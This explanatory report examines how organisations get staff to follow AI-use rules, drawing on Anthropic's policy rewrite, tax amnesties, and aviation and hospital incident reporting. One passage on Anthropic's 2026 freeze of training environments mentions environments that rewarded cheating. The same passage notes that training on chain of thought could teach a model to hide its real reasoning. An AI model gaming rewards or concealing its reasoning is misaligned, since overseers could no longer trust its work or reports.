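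Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds, which made it hard to persuade others of the danger. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

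Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the change for GovAI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead.

Williams and Freund nevertheless worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also point out that a footnote in the earlier policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many people hadn't realised this, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them, so some now trust its promises less. The company still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

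On balance, Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably. They think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't follow. Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards, and it promised more detailed public reports. Staff can flag possible violations anonymously, and a third party checks each year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. Both measures let people outside the leadership say when it has broken a rule.

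The rewrite could have affected how Anthropic's staff treat its internal rules, but neither the company's announcement nor GovAI's analysis includes data on their reaction. Research on procedural fairness gives reasons to expect either more or less compliance. Anthropic changed the policy openly, explained why, and did so before it reached the levels at which the hardest requirements would have applied. But an engineer who saw the company drop a burdensome promise because its competitors hadn't made one might still conclude that she can drop a tedious check that engineers elsewhere don't do.

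Her reasoning would be poor, because Anthropic announced its change and she would be skipping the check in secret. A lab can make the difference clearer by giving engineers a quick way to propose changes to their own rules, with a written answer by a fixed date. To find out whether a rewrite does any harm, it could survey staff anonymously a month before and a month after, asking whether they believe the leadership would delay a profitable release to keep its remaining commitments. At both times, it could also have someone recheck a random sample of sandboxes to see how carefully engineers had verified them.

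## Can an amnesty restore a rule that most people have broken?

An amnesty can help restore a widely broken rule, but probably only if the organisation enforces the rule properly afterwards. Most tax amnesties have had little lasting effect, and an amnesty that people expect to recur can reduce compliance. Standing leniency for people who report themselves has a stronger case in theory, but it gives people little selfish reason to report a violation that their employer is very unlikely to discover.

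### What an amnesty is meant to do

An amnesty can reveal how common violations are and what they involve, because people can report them at little risk. If 300 employees admit to pasting customer data into public chatbots, the security team can ask the providers to delete the data. It can also see which jobs lack a suitable approved tool.

An amnesty can also clear a backlog. Suppose a firm's logs contain 240 old violations and its security team can pursue 10 cases a month. The team would need two years to work through them, and would pursue no new violations in that time. Old violations can also keep people from changing their habits. An employee who has drafted client reports in a forbidden chatbot for a year may be afraid to request an approved tool for the same work, because the request would raise questions about how she has been doing it.

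The most ambitious aim of an amnesty is to move a firm from nearly everyone breaking a rule to nearly everyone following it. In the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 staff, breaking the rule benefits people only while more than 200 of them do it. If an amnesty persuades 900 people to stop at once, the remaining 100 have a reason to stop too. But if only 600 stop, the other 400 carry on, and the 600 soon have a reason to join them again. The amnesty doesn't change the gain from breaking the rule, the sanction or the team's capacity. Unless the firm is confident that nearly everyone will switch, it has to increase enforcement when the amnesty ends.

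### An amnesty in the laboratory

In *Amazing Grace* (1990), Alm, McKee and Beck tested amnesties with and without tougher enforcement. Fonseca and Myles describe the design in *A Survey of Experiments on Tax Compliance*. Economics students received an income in each of 25 rounds and chose how much to declare. They paid 30% tax on what they declared and faced a 4% chance of an audit. The fine was twice the tax they had evaded. The experimenters doubled the tax they collected and shared it equally among the players, to imitate public services. Some groups had an amnesty after round 13. In two groups, the experimenters also raised the audit rate and doubled the fine at that point.

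| Condition | Income declared, rounds 1–13 | Income declared, rounds 14–25 |
|---|---|---|
| No amnesty | 53.2% | 58.5% |
| Surprise amnesty | 51.8% | 44.9% |
| Tougher enforcement, no amnesty | 51.7% | 55.3% |
| Tougher enforcement and surprise amnesty | 57.5% | 68.5% |
| Amnesty announced at the start but never held | 48.8% | 39.8% |
| Amnesty announced at the start and held | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Commitment to a single amnesty | 56.4% | 50.6% |

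Compliance fell by about seven percentage points after a surprise amnesty with no change in enforcement, while it rose by about five points in the group with no amnesty. Compliance rose by 11 points when tougher enforcement came with the amnesty, and by less than four with tougher enforcement alone. Alm and colleagues concluded that enforcement works better with an amnesty than without one.

Chance probably had a large influence on these differences. The first four groups played under the same rules until round 13, yet their averages already ranged from 51.7% to 57.5%. Compliance also rose less with tougher enforcement alone than with no change. And because the instructions avoided words such as "audit", the experiment may have missed the resentment people feel when an authority forgives cheats.

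Fonseca and Myles also report that people complied less when they expected an amnesty. The averages support this only weakly. Of the two groups that were simply told at the start that there would be an amnesty, one declared less in the early rounds than the group with no amnesty, and the other declared more. The group whose promised amnesty never came ended with the lowest compliance, perhaps because its members were still waiting for it.

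### What real tax amnesties have achieved

In *Tax Amnesties*, Le Borgne and Baer (2008) reviewed the theory of tax amnesties and countries' experience with them for the International Monetary Fund. They concluded that the costs often exceed the benefits and successful amnesties are the exception. The most successful ones relied on improving the tax office's ability to enforce the law, which fits the laboratory result.

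Most amnesties also bring in little money. Torgler and Schaltegger (2004), in *Tax Amnesty and Political Participation*, cite a survey of 43 amnesties in American states between 1982 and 1997. Each raised between 0.008% and 2.6% of the state's tax revenue.

The long-run effects of amnesties on tax revenue are hard to detect. Torgler and Schaltegger describe a study of Colorado's tax collections from 1980 to 1989, which found that an amnesty had virtually no effect on their level or trend. Colorado had increased enforcement after the amnesty, so doing that doesn't guarantee success. Ireland's 1988 amnesty has a much better reputation, but Islam's *Tax Amnesty and Tax Revenue* found that it did not significantly alter the path of Irish tax revenue. The clearest change in trend came around 1996, eight years later.

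Some tax amnesties have persuaded people to declare large amounts of assets. The Inter-American Development Bank considers Indonesia's 2016 amnesty the most successful of several it compared. Indonesians declared $367 billion in assets, equal to 40% of the country's annual economic output, and paid the government $11 billion, or about 3% of what they declared. Argentina's amnesty in the same year collected $9.8 billion on $116 billion of assets. Generous terms can persuade people to come forward, but these totals don't show whether those people paid their taxes honestly in later years.

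### Waiting for the next one

An amnesty that nobody expected can't have encouraged the violations it forgives, so it does little to weaken deterrence by itself. Any harm comes from what people expect next. In *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues*, Alm and Beck (1990) concluded that an amnesty can raise compliance if people come to see paying as the norm and expect tougher enforcement the next time, but can reduce it if they expect another amnesty with lax enforcement. Promising never to repeat the amnesty isn't enough to prevent that expectation. In the laboratory, Torgler and Schaltegger found that people who had been through one amnesty became more likely to expect another, even though the experimenters had said there would be none.

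People may also break the rule more in the weeks before an amnesty if they know it is coming. *Strategic Tax Planning for State Tax Amnesties* examined American state programmes between 1982 and 2011 and found signs of this. States that excluded people who had only recently fallen behind collected more tax in the run-up to an amnesty. If an employer announces in March that it will forgive all violations up to the end of May, employees can use a forbidden chatbot in April and May without being punished.

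The people who obeyed the rule may also object. Suppose an analyst has spent two extra hours a week for a year doing by hand what her colleagues did with a banned chatbot. She learns from the amnesty that they each saved about 100 hours and will not be punished. She may also learn for the first time how many of them broke the rule. She could reasonably decide to ignore the next inconvenient rule.

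Voters may share her irritation. Le Borgne (2006), in *Economic and Political Determinants of Tax Amnesties in the U.S. States*, found a significant correlation between holding an amnesty in an election year and the governor losing. This is weak evidence of resentment, because Le Borgne also found that states are more likely to hold amnesties when their finances are in trouble, and voters may have been punishing the governor for the state's finances.

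Discussing an amnesty before deciding on it may improve compliance. Torgler and Schaltegger ran a tax game in which 122 people in Switzerland and Costa Rica voted on whether to have an amnesty. The participants generally rejected it. Compliance rose after the vote, but only when people had been able to discuss the question first. The result is only suggestive, because so few participants were spread over several versions of the game, but a staff meeting to discuss an amnesty would take little time.

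There is some evidence against the gloomier predictions. In a large field experiment in the Dominican Republic, Gil, Holz and colleagues (2023, *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties*) found no sign that their intervention reduced later tax payments. But they were testing messages that encouraged people to use an amnesty, so the experiment can't rule out that the amnesty itself annoyed everyone equally. Cracking down without an amnesty can cause resentment too. TaxConnections, a tax website, argues that a sudden increase in penalties or enforcement seems less fair when people have had no chance to put things right.

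### Americans with secret bank accounts

The best evidence on combining leniency with enforcement comes from the United States, which began pursuing undeclared foreign bank accounts in 2008. The government forced the Swiss bank UBS to identify 4,450 customers and pressed tax havens to share information. It also offered leniency to account holders who confessed between March and October 2009.

*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) used tax records to study the response to the amnesty. Participants escaped criminal prosecution, but they owed six years of back taxes with interest, a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax and another of 20% of the assets they disclosed. Someone with $1 million in a secret account would owe $200,000 for the penalty on assets, while the usual penalty for wilfully failing to report the account was $500,000 for each violation.

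About 90,000 Americans living in the United States reported foreign accounts for the first time in 2009, compared with about 40,000 in a normal year. The extra 50,000 people disclosed accounts worth about $100 billion, and the government gained between $0.6 billion and $1.2 billion a year in tax. This was a substantial success, but most offshore wealth probably stayed hidden, since one estimate puts Americans' total at about $1 trillion.

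Only about 15,000 people used the official programme. The other 35,000 or so made what Johannesen and colleagues call quiet disclosures, in which they began reporting their accounts but said nothing about the past. They avoided the programme's penalties but risked prosecution if the government found out.

People seem to have confessed where they thought the government was likely to find out. About 45% of the programme's participants disclosed a Swiss account, compared with fewer than 10% of the people who reported quietly because of the crackdown. More than 10% of the quiet group had accounts in the Cayman Islands, which the crackdown had not targeted, but hardly anyone in the programme did. The study can't separate the effect of the programme from that of the crackdown. Still, this pattern suggests the programme would have attracted few people without a credible threat.

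An employer should expect quiet disclosures too, since many employees who stop using a forbidden chatbot will switch to the approved one without telling anyone. A tax office can be fairly content with this because it collects the tax from then on. A security team has more reason to want the confession because it can't clean up a leak it doesn't know about. The number of confessions will also understate how many people have changed, so the employer should survey staff anonymously before and after the amnesty.

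The American government repeated its offer in 2011 and 2012, which would normally encourage people to wait. But each new programme raised the penalty on the account, so people who waited paid more. The government also introduced lower penalties for less serious cases, because some people who owed little tax had joined in 2009 and paid the full penalty on their assets.

### A permanent offer

The IMF's *An Economic Analysis of Tax Amnesties* (1989) concluded that short amnesties were unlikely to raise enough revenue to justify the risk of weakening future compliance, but that a lower penalty for people who disclose their own evasion might be a good general policy. If the lower penalty is always available, people have no reason to wait for it. Aviation regulators have a standing offer of this kind for pilots who report mistakes.

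Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how lenient the offer should be. Suppose someone who hides a violation faces a sanction s with probability p, while someone who reports it pays a smaller sanction r for certain. If she cares only about the expected cost, she reports when

$$r \le ps$$

If an employee who hides a violation has a 5% chance of being caught and fined $500, the expected fine is $25. The employer can charge people who report themselves up to $25 and still expect them to come forward. At $25, deterrence is unchanged, because breaking the rule costs the same on average whether the employee confesses or hides it. If reporting were free, someone who stood to gain $10 from a violation would break the rule and then report it.

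In practice, the $25 could be half an hour of training for someone whose time is worth $50 an hour. People could start to see a small, certain sanction as a price, as they did with the day-care fine. The firm should therefore also make clear that the sanction will rise if the same person keeps reporting the same violation.

The model also suggests how to resolve the dilemma of the insurance analyst who pasted a customer list into a chatbot. She had a 5% chance of being caught. If dismissal would cost her $20,000, staying silent has an expected cost of $1,000. The firm can keep dismissal for people who conceal a leak and give a written warning to people who report one. The warning would cost her $500, so she would do better to report. This weakens deterrence somewhat, because a violator can now limit her cost to $500, but the firm learns of the leak while it can still help the customers.

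A firm should offer less leniency once it is close to finding the violator on its own. Suppose the security team has narrowed a leak down to a few people, and the analyst's chance of being caught is now 80%. With a $500 sanction, her expected cost of staying silent is $400, so she will confess even if the sanction for confessing is almost that much. If the firm is as lenient at that stage as it was earlier, people have a reason to wait and see whether anyone investigates before they confess.

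In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority saves money because it doesn't have to investigate people who confess. But it also has to process every confession. If an investigation costs c and processing a case costs d, the saving per violator is

$$pc-(1-p)d$$

If p is 5%, an investigation costs $1,000 and processing costs $100, then for each confession the firm saves an average of $50 on investigations but spends an extra $95 on processing. It would lose $45 every time an employee confessed to rewording a harmless email. A report about customer data is worth much more than $45 if it lets the security team delete the data in time, so the firm should ask for reports only where it can do something useful with them.

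Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why people often don't confess in practice. The discount for confessing may be too small, as they note real discounts often are. People may underestimate the sanction or their chance of being caught, or not realise that they have broken a rule, and some know that they are unlikely to be caught.

### When nobody would ever find out

People who are unlikely to be caught are the largest problem for AI rules. Suppose an employee pastes customer data into a chatbot on her own phone, and the chance that anyone discovers it is one in 1,000. If the sanction is $500, staying silent has an expected cost of 50 cents. Even if an amnesty removes the sanction for reporting, the form takes ten minutes, so she has no selfish reason to fill it in. Raising the sanction to $20,000 increases the expected cost only to $20, which may still not outweigh the embarrassment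 of confessing.

But when detection is this unlikely, promising not to punish people who report themselves loses almost no deterrence, because the deterrent was worth only 50 cents. The promise will bring in reports from people who feel responsible for the customers and kept silent only because they feared punishment. A firm that can't see what happens on personal phones should therefore be most lenient about violations there. The exception is someone who meant to do harm, such as an employee who was selling the data.

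This leniency could still weaken the rule if people concluded that the firm didn't care much about it. The firm can reduce that risk by responding seriously to each report, for example by having the employee help trace what she uploaded. She would learn that the leak mattered, even though nobody punished her for admitting it.

### Amnesties for shadow AI

Several publications and consultancies recommend AI amnesties to employers. Built In's *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees* argues that shadow AI is a kind of market research, since people who risk their jobs to use a tool probably find it valuable. Business Age's *Why leaders need an AI amnesty in the workplace* says staff could also use an amnesty to admit what they don't understand about AI.

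EPC Group, a consultancy, offers the most detailed plan. The firm makes one list of the data that has left its systems and another of the employees who have found the best uses for AI. It then rebuilds the most useful workflows with approved tools and names the employee who invented each one as its owner. It also publicly retires the old policy and promises to decide on future requests within days.

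This is opinion, and EPC Group is a company that advises on such projects. Published results from AI amnesties are hard to find. Parts of the plan fit evidence from elsewhere, especially making decisions quickly and publicly retiring a rule that staff have learned to ignore. But rewarding the inventors is risky, because an employee who asked to use the same chatbot and accepted the refusal would see a colleague promoted for work done with it without permission. The firm could reduce the unfairness by reopening every request it had refused and giving those employees the same chance to lead a project.

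A firm would have trouble testing an amnesty by running it in half its offices first, because staff in the other half would hear about it and expect their own. It could instead hold the amnesty everywhere on the same day, then start monthly audits immediately in a randomly chosen half of the offices and six months later in the rest. Comparing violations in the two groups after five months would test whether an amnesty needs enforcement to work.

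### A pause for repairs at Anthropic

Anthropic's April 2026 freeze on its training environments is a partial parallel to an amnesty. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The freeze concerned faulty environments, and Anthropic did not accuse the engineers who had built them of breaking rules or offer them leniency for confessing.

But Anthropic did try to clear a backlog and raise the standard at the same time. Besides the environments that rewarded cheating, it had found that some training runs had accidentally trained models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations and found other faults that had built up as the code grew messier.

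During the freeze, Anthropic asked environment owners to test and fix their environments while other teams rebuilt the underlying software and the review process. Each fixed environment then needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run.

An employer could copy two features of this approach. Owners had time set aside for repairs, so an engineer who found a fault didn't have to choose between fixing it and meeting a deadline. The company also didn't rely on owners' word that they had fixed everything. The employer could give each team two days to list its AI workflows and move them to approved tools, then have the security team check the new versions before anyone used them with customer data.

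Anthropic doesn't report how many faults the owners found and how many its monitors found, so the episode can't show how candid people are about their own work when they have time to fix it.

### Terms to settle before announcing one

The tax lawyer Rukundo proposes a model amnesty that is permanent, covers only voluntary disclosures, treats intentional and unintentional violations differently, and has clear terms. A permanent amnesty is a standing policy of leniency, and it suits most AI violations better than a temporary one. A temporary amnesty is useful mainly when an employer is replacing a rule that nearly everyone has broken, and the employer has to settle several questions before offering it.

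The amnesty should last long enough for people to change how they work, probably weeks rather than days. The approved tool has to be ready when the amnesty starts. If it arrives a month later, staff will admit to using the forbidden chatbot and then keep using it because they have no alternative.

The amnesty should cover only violations committed before the firm first mentions it, even if that mention is in a staff consultation, so that nobody gains by breaking the rule while the firm is still discussing the details. The firm should also specify in the announcement which violations it wants staff to disclose. If it asks about "any misuse of AI", it will get hundreds of reports from people who used AI to reword emails, and it may deter someone who uploaded payroll data from coming forward.

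The American offshore programme excluded people who were already under investigation. An employer's amnesty should normally do the same when the case is serious, because the employer learns little from a confession to something it has already found. The employer can close minor old cases by giving advice, which clears the backlog. The amnesty should also exclude theft and other deliberate harm.

Employees will want to know how the firm will use their disclosures. Torgler and Schaltegger write that tax evaders may avoid an amnesty because they fear the government will later use their disclosures against them. They note that Italy's 1982 amnesty addressed this fear by limiting what the tax office could learn. An employer can't go that far, because it needs the details to contain a leak, and the law may require it to tell customers or a regulator. But it can promise in writing that only the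 security team will see the names, and that managers will not use the disclosures in discipline, performance reviews or decisions about pay.

Finally, the firm should announce which violations it will pursue first after the amnesty closes and what sanction they will carry, and it should have enough staff to pursue them. Standing leniency should begin the day after the amnesty closes, so that someone who makes a mistake the following week still has a reason to report it. If the firm doesn't act on the first few concealed violations, its staff will reasonably conclude that there will be another amnesty.

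## What makes people report incidents and mistakes honestly?

People are more willing to report a mistake when the person who receives the report can't punish them and when they can see that someone acts on reports. But many incidents go unreported because nobody realises they should be reported. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, hospitals and company hotlines. AI adds a complication because admitting to using it can damage an employee's reputation even when she has broken no rule.

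### How pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

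The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA asked NASA to run it, recognising that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system (AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). NASA bars the people who handle the reports from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

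NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. Suppose a pilot strays from her assigned altitude. She fills in a form with her name and contact details on a strip at the top. Two analysts screen it within five working days, and if they select it for detailed analysis, one of them may phone her to clarify something. NASA then removes everything that could identify her. It returns the strip to her with a date stamp, as proof that she reported, and keeps no copy. NASA then adds the anonymous report to a public database and destroys the original.

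If a report describes a hazard that needs fixing quickly, NASA sends out an alert, which also leaves out names. In 2023, one alert led the FAA to find that its charts for pilots and for controllers showed the same holding pattern running in different directions.

The pilot gets two kinds of protection, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA will not use her report against her. It may still learn about the violation in another way, for instance from a controller, and formally find that she broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets these conditions:

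- The violation was inadvertent.
- She sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she noticed it or should have noticed it.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The case did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the names still attached.

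Unlike confessing to an employer, filing a report doesn't increase the pilot's chance of being caught, because the FAA learns nothing about her from it. The report therefore works like free insurance. If there is a 2% chance that the FAA will hear about the violation from someone else, and a suspension would cost her $20,000, having the suspension waived is worth $400 to her. The report probably takes less than an hour to write. She can't rely on the waiver repeatedly, because a finding of violation disqualifies her for the next five years.

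Aviation staff trust the system. NASA received about 400 reports a month at the start and now generally receives more than 10,000. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. But NASA says it is impossible to know how many accidents the system has prevented.

An employer could copy parts of this, but not for a leak of customer data, which its security team has to contain within hours. A neutral recipient is better suited to reports of near misses and bad procedures. In a small organisation, removing the name from a report may not hide who wrote it if only three people could have run the test it describes. Several organisations could pool their reports, which would make individuals harder to identify and spread warnings more widely.

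### Honest error, risk-taking and recklessness

The FAA's waiver distinguishes inadvertent violations from deliberate ones. "Just culture", an approach that began in aviation and spread to hospitals, makes a finer distinction. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, set it out for hospital managers in 2001. The examples in the table are invented.

| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An engineer misreads a confusing setting and leaves a test sandbox online | Support her and make the setting clearer |
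| Risk-taking | She skips the sandbox check because it has never found anything | Coach her and remove the reasons for skipping it |
| Recklessness | She knows the sandbox is online and runs a hacking test anyway to save time | Sanction her |

The response to an incident depends on what the person involved knew and chose, not on how much harm followed. This should encourage reporting, because people who make honest errors know in advance that they won't be punished for them. It also gives conscientious staff some assurance that colleagues can't escape the consequences of recklessness by reporting it.

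The psychologist James Reason proposed testing whether someone deserves blame by asking whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same thing in their place. If so, the fault is more likely in the system. This test is less useful for AI rules that most people break, because nearly every violator would pass it. In that case, the employer should fix the rule or the tools before blaming individuals. The test becomes useful again once most people comply.

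Critics object that the categories are less clear than they look. Sidney Dekker, who studies safety, argues that the important question is who draws the line between them. A manager who set an impossible deadline has a motive to call a skipped check reckless. If staff expect that, the promise not to punish honest errors won't reassure them.

Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge conduct. In 1991, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney took real cases, changed temporary harm to permanent harm in some of them, and asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care. The share who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent, although the care was the same. The people who classify a violation should therefore come from outside the violator's chain of command and, where possible, classify it before they learn what harm it did.

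Dekker's objection is a good reason to be careful about who classifies violations, but not to drop the categories. An organisation that punishes only some conduct has to draw a line somewhere, and staff can more easily predict where it falls if it is published. Aviation's own line depends partly on luck, because a pilot who makes an honest error can get the waiver if she misses a mountain but not if she hits it.

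### Harm that hospital staff don't report

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found that investigators detected more drug errors in hospital units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a correlation of 0.74. Edmondson had expected units with better leadership to have fewer errors. The investigators studied eight units over six months, using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential reports from staff. The rate they detected ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days.

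Edmondson's explanation is that people in the well-led units were more willing to report errors. The correlation was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that also appeared in patients' charts. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. With one exception, the ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

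With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledges that the study couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors that investigators detected. The study can therefore show only that a high error count is poor evidence that a unit is dangerous, not that the open units were safer.

A later study measured harm without relying on staff to report it. Reviewers for the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) searched the medical records of 780 patients for harm caused by medical care. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their staff had reported it. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) shows that staff had reported 40 of the 293 cases of harm it covers (14%), including only two of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability.

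Hospital staff seem to have left harm unreported more because they didn't see it as something to report than because they were afraid. Administrators gave this explanation for 62% of all the cases, and said the harm was often a known side effect or involved no obvious error. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter problems. Hospital safety efforts often focus on falls. None of the 34 hospitals where the inspector general interviewed administrators kept a list of events that staff had to report. However, the administrators were explaining why other people hadn't reported harm, and they may have been reluctant to say that staff were afraid of them.

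AI incidents may be even easier to overlook. Suppose a chatbot invents a sales figure and an employee spots it just before sending a report to a client. She will probably correct it and not think to report it, although the same error could get past a colleague next week. As with an amnesty, the employer should specify what to report, ideally with a short list of examples.

Hospitals seem to have become better at detecting patient harm since 2012. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, found that they had missed about half of the harm, compared with 86% in the earlier study. But the new figure also counts harm as captured if hospitals found it in ways other than staff reports, such as by reviewing records, so it doesn't show that staff have become more willing to report. Hospitals may also have missed more than the new figure suggests, because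 it was unclear whether they had captured another 16% of the cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

Staff also need reason to think that reporting is worth the trouble. In a survey of about 6,000 hospital staff, the frequency of reporting correlated at 0.38 with feedback about errors, but at only 0.12 with a non-punitive response to them (*Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals*). These are opinions from a single questionnaire, so they are weak evidence about cause. Still, giving feedback takes little effort. A security team can reply to every incident report within a week, explaining what it changed or why it changed nothing.

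### Estimating how much goes unreported

An organisation can't treat the number of reports as the number of incidents. Aviation safety reports to NASA fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. They recovered to 106,087 in 2023, which NASA called a sign of a healthy safety culture (AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*). But that was slightly fewer than in 2019, so the rise may have been mostly due to the return of air traffic.

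An employer can do better by checking reports against a second source, as the inspector general did with medical records. Suppose a firm receives 120 reports in a quarter from staff who have pasted customer data into a chatbot. Its auditors examine a random sample of logs and find 100 such incidents, 15 of which staff had reported. The estimated reporting rate is 15%, so the 120 reports imply about 800 incidents. In general, the estimated number of incidents is

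$$N = \frac{R \times L}{B}$$

where R is the number of reports, L is the number of incidents the auditors found in the logs, and B is the number that appear in both.

The firm then promises not to punish people who report themselves. The next quarter it receives 180 reports. Its auditors again find 100 incidents in the logs, but this time staff had reported 30 of them. The estimate is now 180 × 100 / 30, or 600 incidents. Reports have risen by half, while incidents seem to have fallen by a quarter. A manager who looked only at the reports would conclude that the promise had made things worse.

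Based on these samples, the reporting rate probably rose, but the samples are too small to show whether incidents fell. The true change in incidents could be anything from a fall of more than half to a rise of about 30%. The firm would need several more quarters of data, or a larger sample of logs, to find out.

The method assumes that people are as likely to report incidents the logs miss as incidents the logs record, which is doubtful for personal phones. Suppose there were 700 incidents on work laptops in the first quarter, of which staff reported 15%, and 500 on phones, of which they reported 3%. The firm would still receive 120 reports and estimate 800 incidents, when the true number was 1,200. It should therefore use only reports about work laptops in the estimate and treat the number of phone incidents as unknown.

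A firm should not reward managers for a low number of reports, because the easiest way for a manager to lower the number is to make reporting unpleasant.

### Hotlines and retaliation

Many companies have a hotline for reporting misconduct, often run by an outside firm. In a 2020 study of more than a million reports to the hotlines of American public companies, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over three years.

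This fits Edmondson's finding that a high number of reports can be a good sign. It also counts against the common fear that encouraging reports will mainly create legal trouble. But it doesn't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because a company that encourages staff to speak up is probably well run in other ways too.

A company can also have a hotline that doesn't work. In a study published in 2020, Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of about 250 companies by submitting enquiries about possible misconduct. About a fifth had some obstacle to reporting, such as a phone number that didn't work. An employer can run the same test in an afternoon by asking someone outside the security team to submit an invented AI incident and recording how long it takes to get a useful reply.

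A working hotline is of little use to employees who expect to be fired for calling it. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that when American states made unemployment benefits more generous, which makes dismissal less costly to employees, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the government. The changes in benefits had nothing to do with any particular company's safety, so the study isolates the effect of fear of retaliation fairly convincingly, though benefits can also affect the local economy.

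The finding suggests that people consider what will happen to them if a promise of protection fails. A lab could make its promise more credible by agreeing in the employment contract to pay an employee a year's salary if an independent panel finds that it retaliated against them. It could also ask someone outside management to compare the pay rises, promotions and departures of people who reported concerns with those of similar colleagues who didn't. A gap would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove retaliation, since unhappy employees may be more likely both to report and to leave.

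### The cost of admitting to AI use

An employee who reports that she pasted customer data into a chatbot also reveals that she uses one. Others may think less of her for using it, even if her employer never punishes her for the leak. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to judge them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did judge AI users that way.

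In one experiment, participants judged employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than employees who got other help or none. In another, participants had a financial incentive to choose well when hiring someone for a task, and those who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*).

Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments in which some people learned that someone had used AI for a piece of work and others didn't. Trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used it for grading, and by 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it (University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so requiring everyone to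 disclose AI use may not prevent the loss of trust.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even further when a third party exposed someone's AI use than when the person disclosed it. An employee therefore faces much the same choice as someone deciding whether to confess a violation. Suppose that disclosure would reduce her manager's trust by 20% and exposure would reduce it by 40%. If trust is all she cares about, she should disclose only if the chance of exposure is above 50%, and for most uses of a chatbot it is far lower.

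In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked engineers at a large Chinese technology company to review identical code. Reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. It may shrink as more people use AI.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) express that penalty as 0.31 standard deviations in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. It was 0.46 among reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves and 0.02 among those who had.

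Their own experiment, with 447 software engineers at Microsoft, found no clear penalty for disclosing AI use. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for whether the author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. Disclosing AI use lowered the author's perceived competence by 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of these engineers (98%) used AI to write code themselves. Some may not have noticed the AI label, which appeared in a short message above the code, but more engineers mentioned AI in their comments when the label was there.

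Schilke and Reimann are less optimistic, because in their experiments people who liked technology lost less trust but still lost some. The studies measured different things, since a reviewer can test code, while a student has to trust the professor who graded her essay. The stigma probably fades first where everyone uses AI and can check the results. It will probably last longer in teams where only a few people use AI, and those people have the most reason to hide their use.

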